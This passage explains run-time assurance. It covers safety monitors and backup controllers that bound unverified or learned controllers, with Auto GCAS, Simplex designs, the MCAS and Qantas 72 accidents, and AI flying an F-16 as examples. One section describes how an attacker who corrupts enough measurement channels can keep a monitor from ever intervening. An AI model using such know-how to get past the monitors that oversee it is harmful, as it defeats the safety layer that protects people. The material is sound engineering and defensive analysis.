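The requirements also forbid a recovery during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, turn the system off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Each of these provisions prevents some harm or annoyance, but also allows the aircraft to hit the ground in some situations without the system intervening. Acting late also adds risk, because it leaves less height to absorb an error in the terrain map.

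The rule about failed subsystems guards against false alarms that could cause a crash. If the navigation unit wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, an automatic recovery maneuver could roll it inverted and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore runs continuous hardware and software checks on its inputs. The Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72 both illustrate why such checks are important.

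### Counting the pilots saved

Published totals of the aircraft and pilots saved by the system differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported four pilots saved as of August 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. Neither of the last two totals has an end date.

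The four totals probably come from one running count at different times, because each of the last two is exactly one aircraft and one pilot higher than the one before. The three totals that include aircraft have one more pilot than aircraft, which would fit a single save of a two-seater with both seats occupied. If the totals do come from one count, Lockheed Martin's is the latest, but it is also possible that the company and the Air Force disagree about one incident.

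To count an event as a save, someone must judge that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. This is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time. A count of saves also omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so the count alone cannot show what proportion of potential crashes the system prevents.

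The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, the two figures suggest that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Sources differ on aircraft losses. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses to this kind of crash, while the laboratory's article on the congressional report attributes about half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. Weber's figure may cover more types of aircraft.

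Stopping 98% of ground collisions cuts their number by a factor of fifty, which is excellent when the primary controller is a trained pilot who rarely causes one. The same coverage would be far too low for an unverified controller in an airliner. If that controller failed dangerously 10⁻⁵ times an hour, the monitor would miss 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, which is 200 times the limit for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation.

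Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019, and the F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the system's continuing expansion and upgrades on the F-16.

The system does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the main US Air Force versions of the F-16, but that the service had still lost about one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions. A combined system for both dangers passed its flight tests in 2017. When Price spoke, its manoeuvres and software were ready, but the Air Force could not yet field it because there was no suitable data link for aircraft to exchange their positions.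 Without that link, the monitor could not reliably locate other aircraft.

### From one fighter to the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS does not require the primary controller to be human. If a neural network flew the aircraft, the monitor could still simulate the recovery and compare it with the terrain. Run-time assurance generalises this design by pairing a safety monitor and a backup controller with any kind of primary controller.

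Computer scientists had worked out the general design long before Auto GCAS entered service. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the term "Simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha applied the design to aerospace in 2001, aiming to use "simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller delivers performance, and a simple one, which engineers can verify, protects the system from the complex controller's mistakes. Sha also saw a use for the design where no lives were at stake, such as in semiconductor manufacturing, because a factory that can recover from a bad controller is freer to try one that might work better. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while the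 machine was running.

Backup controllers come in two kinds. Auto GCAS has a recovery controller, which can only escape from danger and must then return control to the pilot. A reversionary controller takes over permanently and completes the journey, usually less well than the primary controller would have. It needs more capability and therefore more verification, but it is the only kind that helps if the primary controller has failed completely.

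### The constraint set and the safe set

To decide when to switch, the monitor needs a precise definition of safety. Engineers describe the machine by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and write each safety limit as a function φᵢ(x) that must not fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is the distance between them minus 30. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies all the limits at this moment:

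C_A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i }

A machine can be in the constraint set even when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It satisfies the limit because it has not hit the wall, but no driver or computer can stop it in time. The safe set, C_S, contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely.

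The mathematical property behind "indefinitely" is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for every t ≥ t₀

Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the machine, so a car with better brakes, or with a backup that applies them harder, has a larger safe set. Overestimating the safe set is worse than underestimating it, because the monitor then lets the machine into states from which the backup cannot save it. An underestimate makes the monitor interrupt the primary controller unnecessarily.

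Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it, which makes checking fast. For a machine with many interacting variables, however, the calculation may be intractable or may produce a set much smaller than the true one. Instead, the system can simulate the backup controller during operation, as Auto GCAS does, and accept a state only if the simulated path stays within the limits. Because the simulation covers a limited time, the path must end in a condition already known to be safe, such as standing still for a car or circling clear of obstacles for an aeroplane. Simulating during operation copes better with changing surroundings, but errors in the model or the sensors distort the path more as it gets longer.

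### A vehicle approaching a wall

For example, a vehicle might be driving straight at a wall at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its backup controller applies the brakes, which slow it by 5 m/s every second. The constraint set contains every state in which the gap to the wall is zero or more. The safe set contains those in which the gap is at least the vehicle's stopping distance.

A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. Here that is 10²/(2 × 5), or 10 metres, so with instant brakes and perfect sensors the monitor could wait until the gap was 10 metres before braking.

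Real brakes take time to act, and so do the monitor's measurement and calculation. If these delays add up to 0.3 seconds and the vehicle holds its speed meanwhile, it covers another 3 metres, so it needs 13. If the distance sensor may also overstate the gap by up to a metre, the monitor must intervene when the reading falls to 14 metres. In general:

required reading = v²/(2b) + v × delay + sensing error

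The calculation assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but the primary controller is still in charge then and may be accelerating. At 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 3.09 metres in the 0.3 seconds instead of 3, and reaches 10.6 m/s. Because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, it then needs 11.24 metres to brake instead of 10. With the sensing error, the total is about 15.3 metres, so a monitor that intervened at 14 could let the vehicle hit the wall even though every component worked within its specification. The designer therefore has to allow for the worst command that the primary controller could give during the delay.

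### Switching to a backup or adjusting the command

A Simplex monitor either passes the primary controller's command unchanged or replaces it entirely. The other main approach is a safety filter, which changes the command as little as it can. Hobbs and colleagues express the filter as an optimisation problem that a computer solves again at every control step:

u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

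subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i

Here u_des is the primary controller's desired command, u_act is the command sent to the machine, and U is the set of commands the machine can physically carry out. The first line picks the permitted command closest to u_des. The conditions in the second line, known as barrier constraints, rule out commands that would take the machine out of the safe set.

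A common way to construct a barrier constraint starts from a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so that it measures the remaining margin. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. When the margin is large, the machine may use it up quickly. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted rate, and at the edge the margin may not shrink at all.

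For the vehicle, leaving out delay and sensing error, the margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, or h = d − v²/10. Its rate of change at 10 m/s is −10 − 2u, where u is the acceleration. If the designer sets α(h) equal to h per second, the constraint becomes u ≤ (h − 10)/2. Suppose the primary controller wants to accelerate at 1 m/s². The two methods then produce these accelerations, in m/s², for a vehicle that is doing 10 m/s at each gap:

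| Gap to the wall | Margin h | Switch | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +1 | +1 |
| 20 m | 10 m | +1 | 0 |
| 14 m | 4 m | +1 | −3 |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

The filter acts earlier and more gently. A passenger would probably prefer this, but it restricts the primary controller in some states from which the vehicle could still have stopped. With a different α, the filter would intervene later and brake harder.

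Filters suit machines that outsiders program. At the Robotarium, a laboratory, small wheeled robots run code that people submit through its website. The staff cannot check every program for collisions, so a filter steers the robots apart only when a user's commands would make them collide.

Specialists disagree about whether switching or filtering is more prone to chatter, a rapid flickering between commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and recommend filters as one remedy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter as a fault of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly. Either method could plausibly chatter, and the details of the design probably matter more than the choice of method. A switch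 can avoid chatter by keeping the backup in control until a release condition is met, as Auto GCAS does.

Jäger and colleagues' stronger objection to filters concerns computing time. The optimisation is quick for machines whose equations have a convenient form, but for others engineers may not be able to guarantee that it will finish before the next command is due. Conflicting constraints can also leave it with no solution. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise keeping a backup controller behind the filter.

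### Why the guarantee covers any primary controller

The argument for the guarantee goes one step at a time. Suppose the machine is in the safe set. The monitor calculates the state that the primary controller's command would lead to, and passes the command if that state is also in the safe set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts and, by definition, keeps the machine in the safe set. Either way, the machine is still in the safe set at the next step, where the same reasoning applies.

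This argument does not depend on how the primary controller chose its command. It holds whether the command comes from a pilot, a neural network or a random number generator, although the backup would be in control much of the time if the commands were random. So engineers do not have to verify the safety layer again each time they retrain the network, and the verification gets no harder as the network grows.

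The guarantee does depend on the safety layer and the machine. The vehicle must start inside the safe set, and three further conditions have to hold:

- **A valid model.** If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², a vehicle that begins its emergency stop at a reading of 14 metres can hit the wall at about 7 m/s. Engineers can allow for a range of road surfaces or winds, at the price of a smaller safe set, but conditions outside the range void the guarantee.
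- **A known state.** The monitor has to know where the machine is and how fast it is moving, to within the error that the designer allowed for. For Auto GCAS, this includes the height of the terrain ahead.
- **A working backup.** The brakes must still work when the monitor calls for them. An F-16 that is flying too slowly cannot carry out the standard recovery, which is one reason for locking the system out at low speed.

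Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, state similar conditions as formal assumptions in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). The check must never approve an unsafe action, a safe action must always exist, and both must hold in the conditions where the vehicle is operating. Given these assumptions, their proof that the system always picks a safe action takes only a few lines. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that the assumptions are true of a real vehicle.

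The primary controller still matters in practice, because its behaviour determines which flaws in the safety layer the machine encounters. Coverage can therefore fall when the primary controller changes even though the safety layer stays the same, as happened with a simulated car whose driver was learning.

Hobbs and colleagues do not recommend run-time assurance for every system, because it adds cost, components that can fail and points of entry for an attacker. If a simple controller can do the whole job, engineers should verify that controller and leave out the safety layer.

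### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

The standards organisation ASTM published its first standard for run-time assurance in 2017, for uncrewed aircraft. It revised the standard in 2021 as F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The revision is still mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but ASTM suggests that parts may apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. One appendix gives ground collision avoidance as a worked example, and another covers an autopilot based on machine learning.

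The standard surrounds the primary controller, an unassured "complex function", with four kinds of component. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch transfers control, and one or more recovery functions act as backup controllers. A safety assessment of the aircraft sets the integrity level of these components, which aviation calls the design assurance level. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the draft of the revision, if the primary controller does a job that would normally demand the highest level, A, then every component that constrains it must meet level A. Much as under IEC 61508, the simple components must meet the strict requirements instead of the complicated one.

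The builder also has to show where the protection applies. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from everything the primary controller is supposed to do, across its range of speeds, sensor distances and other relevant conditions. For every point in that range, the builder must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can then keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the builder must develop it or forbid the aircraft to operate there. ASTM uses "coverage" to mean the conditions in which protection is available, not the share of dangerous failures that the monitor will stop.

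To comply with the standard, a builder derives requirements from it, writes them into the specification of the whole aircraft, and verifies and validates them at that level. The builder may then use a primary controller that could never pass ordinary certification, such as one containing car parts with a long service history but no aviation paperwork, or software whose source code is unavailable. The builder can also improve the controller after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

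Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers to protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data. Their working group was still debating whether the primary controller's output, which both the monitor and the switch read, should first pass through the input manager. The standard leaves the integration of hardware and software to separate work, although isolation depends heavily on it. A fault in the primary controller could therefore delay the monitor and make an aircraft unsafe, even with all four components arranged correctly.

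### Learned controllers on real machines

Nesti and colleagues built a Simplex system that isolates the neural network from the safety components. They used a hypervisor, a program that controls access to memory, processors and devices, to divide a single chip into two virtual computers. The neural network ran on the first under Linux, which they treated as untrustworthy. The second ran the safety monitor and backup controller, and handled the sensors and motors, under an operating system designed for predictable timing. The monitor could treat late output from the network as a fault and switch to the backup controller.

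The team tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep balanced upright, and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The pendulum's equations are simple enough for the team to calculate a region from which the backup controller would certainly regain balance. The team could not write equations covering everything the rover might meet, so it used an envelope of limits on variables such as speed and distance to obstacles. On both machines, the fallback prevented faults by the learned controller from causing failures. The evidence for the pendulum is stronger, because a calculated safe region supports a claim about every state inside it, while trials of an envelope support claims mainly about situations like those tested. Some common causes of failure remained despite the isolation, because both virtual computers depended on the same chip and sensors.

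Jäger and colleagues addressed safe sets that are too small. They gave their robot several backup controllers, calculated safe regions for them in advance, and let the monitor assemble the region that fitted the current situation while the robot drove. The primary controller was a network trained to imitate examples of driving, a method called behavioural cloning. The team tested the system first with the robot's equations, then in a more realistic simulation, and finally on a physical robot following a path. The system kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and it also shielded the learned controller.

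The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to reach a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, and it matters more for a safety monitor because a design based on the average would sometimes have intervened too late.

Bansal and colleagues consider the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. An earlier design from the same line of work, Perception Simplex, guards a self-driving car against obstacles that its neural network misses. A conventional algorithm checks laser measurements and is certain to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. This guarantee sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the safety layer can only stop the car completely, and it may do so when the network has made no mistake.

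In the new design, Synergistic Simplex, when the safety layer rejects an action, it first sends the violated limits to the learned part, which may propose another action. If the new proposal passes the check, the car uses it. Otherwise, the safety layer takes over. This takes some time, but the safety layer still makes the final decision.

The second change, which is more contentious, lets the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are, so that it can ignore an obstacle outside the car's path. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable information. Bansal and colleagues justify the exception with a graph of the dependencies between functions. The lane detector does not use the output of the obstacle detector that the safety layer is checking, so an error in one cannot spread to the other. This rules out cascading failures, but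 a common cause could still make both detectors fail, because they can draw on the same sensors. For example, heavy spray from a lorry could hide an obstacle and blur the lane markings at the same moment.

### AI agents in the F-16

In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed a report that AI aboard the X-62A, an experimental jet converted from an F-16, had evaded a simulated missile. The protection described in press accounts came from people. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026), a weaker source whose headline wrongly calls the attack real, reports that two pilots sat in the cockpit with their hands off the stick.

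Over Arizona, the pilot was the primary controller and the computer served as the monitor and backup. On the X-62A, the roles were reversed, with the AI flying and the pilots there to step in. ASTM's standard allows both arrangements, since a person may serve as either the complex function or the recovery function.

A human monitor's great advantage is that a test pilot can notice strange behaviour that nobody thought to write into a constraint set. But people react slowly. The student's dive in 2016 took less than ten seconds, and a pilot watching an AI has to work out whether a violent manoeuvre is a mistake, since fighters also manoeuvre violently to evade missiles.

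An error by the AI could also disable its human backup, because a turn at nine times the force of gravity can make a pilot black out. A second pilot in the same cockpit would feel the same force, and so would not be an independent safeguard against this failure. An automatic ground collision avoidance system would still work if it could override the AI's commands as well as the pilot's.

The Air Force's VENOM programme is testing autonomy software on six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) reports that the software sits on top of unchanged core avionics, and that a human pilot still commands the take-off and can override the software at any time. The journal credits this arrangement with keeping certification short. The arrangement has this effect because, as run-time assurance predicts, engineers can keep changing the software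 without certifying the rest of the aircraft again.

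## The Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72

Auto GCAS locks itself out when its own checks find a fault, but automation on the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A330 pushed the nose down in response to false angle-of-attack readings. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and at least 119 people were injured on Qantas Flight 72, an A330.

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the air flowing towards it. It differs from pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon, so an aircraft sinking fast with its nose level has a high angle of attack. A larger angle of attack gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the air separates from the top of the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose corrects this. If a sensor reads falsely high, a computer that makes this correction will push down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally.

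### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines tended to lift the nose, which changed how the controls felt. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

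Boeing designed MCAS as a handling function, not as a governing layer to supervise the pilots or another computer. Press reports, including one from Euronews (2019), called it an anti-stall system, which makes it sound more like a safety monitor than it was. It resembled a governing layer in that it could move the controls against the pilot's wishes based on a sensor reading. The accidents are therefore good evidence about the dangers of that kind of authority, but poor evidence about whether a separate safety layer can contain an unreliable controller, which MCAS was not designed to do.

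### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS to work only at high speed. It needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to activate, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A high angle of attack could now activate MCAS without any other sign of trouble, and MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

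The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately. If the pilot used the trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. If a pilot reversed 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four activations, although MCAS had never exceeded its limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

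### Pilots as the backup

Aviation rules sort failures into four levels (minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic) and require the worse ones to be rarer. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the second-lowest level, a rating that depended on pilots handling the fault. According to FLYING, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise it as runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself, and so left MCAS out of their training.

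Besides activating MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and bring up messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. A pilot has to work out which of these alarms matters while the nose keeps dropping.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing's hazard assessment had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The board was criticising these assumptions, and said it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

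In run-time assurance terms, the pilots were the backup controller if MCAS failed. Boeing's assessment relied on them without establishing how well they would respond amid the alarms that the same sensor fault would cause.

### The two accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that maintenance staff had recently installed. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the crash and published *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). According to Malaysiakini, the KNKT found that a Florida repair firm had miscalibrated the sensor and that Lion Air's staff had probably not tested it during installation. The firm disputed the FAA's separate findings against it.

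A different crew had met similar problems on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, but their success was weak evidence that the human backup would work on the next flight. KNKT found that the crew's defect report was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault. The next crew lost control after MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

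Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then, pilots had instructions to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and the Ethiopian crew did so. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. The procedure could work only if the crew carried it out early enough.

### The redesign

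Air101 (2019) described Boeing's changes while they were in progress. MCAS would read both sensors and could not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. After activating once, it could not activate again until the problem was resolved. Boeing also limited MCAS's total authority so that a pilot could always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The FAA had an independent team of safety and flight-test experts evaluate the redesign (*737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*).

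Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. Switching off when they disagree is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly the MAX without it. It is less satisfactory for a layer meant to prevent crashes, because the danger remains. The comparison also fails if a shared cause makes both sensors wrong by a similar amount.

### Qantas Flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit, and computers that compare all three readings. Its "high angle of attack protection" is much closer to a governing layer than MCAS was. If the angle of attack gets too high, the protection commands the nose down even if the pilot is pulling it up. But it runs in the same flight computers that carry out the pilot's ordinary commands, so it is not isolated from the layer it governs.

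On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew when one air data unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other aircraft systems. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another. The unit marked its false angle-of-attack readings as valid.

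The flight computers had a filter for bad readings, which worked as follows:

1. They compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. They normally used the average of readings 1 and 2. For most other quantities they used the middle of the three values, but sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft, so a sideways airflow could mislead both and make the middle value wrong.
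3. If reading 1 or 2 jumped away from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average of readings 1 and 2, without first checking it against the third sensor.

A single spike had no effect, because it was over before the 1.2 seconds ran out. A lasting error had no effect either, because the computers rejected the unit after one second. But a short spike followed by another, present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, went straight through. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with these values:

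| Moment | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the first spike | false | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds after it began, during another spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |

The computers responded by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. The protection contributed four degrees of this false command. The other six came from a function that compensates for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack. This function was closer in purpose to MCAS than the protection was.

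The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for nearly two seconds the computers did not respond. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet before climbing back. More than 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, landing 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

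### Redundant computers with the same mistake

Three of the A330's five flight-control computers were primary computers, which could calculate the commands for the whole aircraft. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, with separate processors and power supplies. Different teams had written the software for the two channels from the same specification. This protected well against a broken chip or a programming error, but the mistake was in the specification, so both channels of all three primary computers had it.

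During the first pitch-down, the channels disagreed, but only because they had sampled the readings at slightly different moments. Control passed to other primary computers. One of them, using the same algorithm, commanded the second pitch-down when a new pattern of spikes arrived.

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and an earlier version of the algorithm rejected sensor 1, the only correct one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. In the safety assessment of the new version, engineers considered a false pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and rated it hazardous. But they found only one way it could happen, which was two units failing at once, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion hours.

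Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's list of possible failures did not include a unit that produced repeated spikes. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes. Airbus later removed the memory and added a check for oscillating readings.

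### Was the protection worth having?

By the end of 2009, A330s and the similar A340s had flown over 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only known case of this kind. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the ATSB judged acceptable for a hazardous failure, for which the limit was 10⁻⁷. Because this estimate rests on one event, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷. Airbus had aimed for 10⁻⁹. At that rate, the chance of even one such event in 28 million hours would have been less than 3%.

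The case for the protection is that stalls in large aircraft can kill everyone aboard. In June 2009, another A330, Air France Flight 447, lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic. Its computers withdrew the stall protection, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. Airbus also points out that its computer-controlled aircraft have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. That comparison is less persuasive, because engines, training and warning systems improved over the same period.

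Properly weighing the protection's benefits against its harms would require a count of the stalls it has prevented, and many of those would have left no accident to investigate. Even so, the protection seems to have done more good than harm if it has prevented even one crash, because the one pitch-down in 28 million hours killed nobody. On the 737 MAX, MCAS plainly did more harm than good. It made the aircraft handle more like older 737s, but in its original form it contributed to two crashes within five months.

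### Authority and the cost of a false intervention

The formula λ × (1 − c), for the primary controller's dangerous failures that get past a layer with coverage c, leaves out accidents that the layer itself causes. If the layer intervenes falsely f times an hour, and a share d of those interventions cause an accident, the total is:

accident rate = λ × (1 − c) + f × d

Suppose the safety layer misses only 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, which meets aviation's limit. If it also intervenes falsely once in a million hours, and one in 100 false interventions causes a crash, it would cause 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour, ten times as many as it fails to prevent.

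Giving the layer more authority tends to increase both c and d, because a stronger command can rescue the aircraft from a worse position but can also do more damage when the aircraft is not in danger. A governing layer therefore needs its own hazard analysis, which treats the layer as a possible cause of accidents. The analysis has to cover a false intervention that happens at the worst moment, one that repeats, and one that happens while the same fault is distracting the crew. The problem also occurs outside aviation, as when an automated Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

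Designers can reduce d by limiting when the layer acts, as well as how strongly. Below 500 feet, the A330's protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds. Since the computers rejected any unit that was wrong for more than one second, spikes from a single unit could not trigger the protection below that height. The compensation function did not operate at landing speeds. These limits are part of why the ATSB thought the flaw was very unlikely to destroy an aircraft. MCAS, by contrast, could act soon after take-off, when the aircraft had little height to recover.

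Limits on authority also reduce coverage somewhat. In a real stall below 500 feet, the A330's protection would not help the pilots for two seconds.

### Run-time assurance with corrupted measurements

The run-time guarantee requires the monitor's estimate of the machine's state to be accurate to within the error its designer allowed for. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when such an estimate is possible if an attacker controls some of the measurements. The setting is a mobile phone network, in which a learned controller shifts traffic between cells and a verified fallback takes over if a cell is close to overload. Many of the measurements come from customers' handsets, which an attacker can own.

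Suppose the attacker can corrupt any q measurement channels, and the monitor does not know which. The monitor waits until the system has left its trigger set, a region inside the safe limits. Without measurement noise, such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system is "2q-sparse observable" for the quantity that matters to safety, meaning that after any 2q channels are deleted, the remaining ones still determine that quantity.

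The number is 2q instead of q because the monitor has to rule out false explanations as well as false readings. Suppose two sensors measure the same angle, one reads 3 degrees and the other 20, and the attacker controls one of them. Either reading could be the true one. If a third sensor also reads 3 degrees, then 3 is the true reading, because only one of the three can be false. When all the sensors measure the same thing directly, there must be at least 2q + 1 of them.

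MCAS read only one sensor, so by this rule it could not tolerate a false reading. The redesigned version reads two and switches off when they disagree, because it cannot determine which is false. Flight 72 had three readings, one of them false, which was enough information to find the true angle, but the algorithm failed to use it. Meeting the condition therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will work correctly.

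### Why an attacker differs from random error

Engineers can measure the rate of random errors. If each of three sensors fails independently on one flight in 10,000, two of them will fail on the same flight about three times in 100 million, and they will rarely agree on the same wrong value. Engineers can compare that risk with a limit or widen the safety margin. An attacker who can reach two sensors will make them agree on a wrong value every time. The A330's algorithm would then have rejected the one correct reading, a possibility that Airbus had accepted because it considered two simultaneous failures extremely improbable.

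Al-Eryani simulated an attack on a network of six cells with eight measurement channels, which can tolerate one corrupted channel. The attacker corrupted two and drove the network towards overload, while making the readings fit a harmless explanation as well as they fit the true one. A monitor that accepted the harmless explanation never intervened in 30 steps, while the true load deviation rose to nearly 53 times the safe limit. More computing power or a better detector would not help, because the readings are the same in the safe and unsafe cases. A cruder monitor that averaged the conflicting evidence intervened in time, but it is not guaranteed to do so against other attacks.

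One fault, not an attacker, produced a long series of spikes on Flight 72. Because the spikes were not independent random errors, two of them 1.2 seconds apart were far more likely than Airbus's experience of occasional single spikes suggested. Al-Eryani's condition allows the corrupted channels to carry any values, so it also covers faults that nobody has thought to list.

There is a safer way to use ambiguous readings. The monitor can consider every state that fits them and hand over to the fallback if any of those states is too close to the limit. In the simulation, this monitor intervened at step 13 and kept the deviation to 0.58 of the limit. Its drawback is that it may intervene when nothing is wrong. With measurement noise of at most v, it avoids needless interventions only if

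γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

where γ measures how clearly the channels that remain after deleting any 2q of them reveal the safety-relevant quantity, τ is the level at which the monitor intervenes, and τ₀ is the level up to which the learned controller should be free to operate. Noisier sensors therefore require either clearer measurements or a wider gap between the two levels. In one example, γ is 0.913 and the levels are 0.30 and 0.20, so the monitor can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046.

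Measurements that an attacker cannot influence help most. With two such counters inside the base stations, the simulated network could tolerate one corrupted handset channel. With three, it could tolerate false data from all six handset channels at once, because the trusted counters alone were enough to determine the state. These numbers come from a simplified linear model of one small network and do not carry over to aircraft. It still seems sound to give safety monitors in other machines enough trustworthy sensors to work without the rest.

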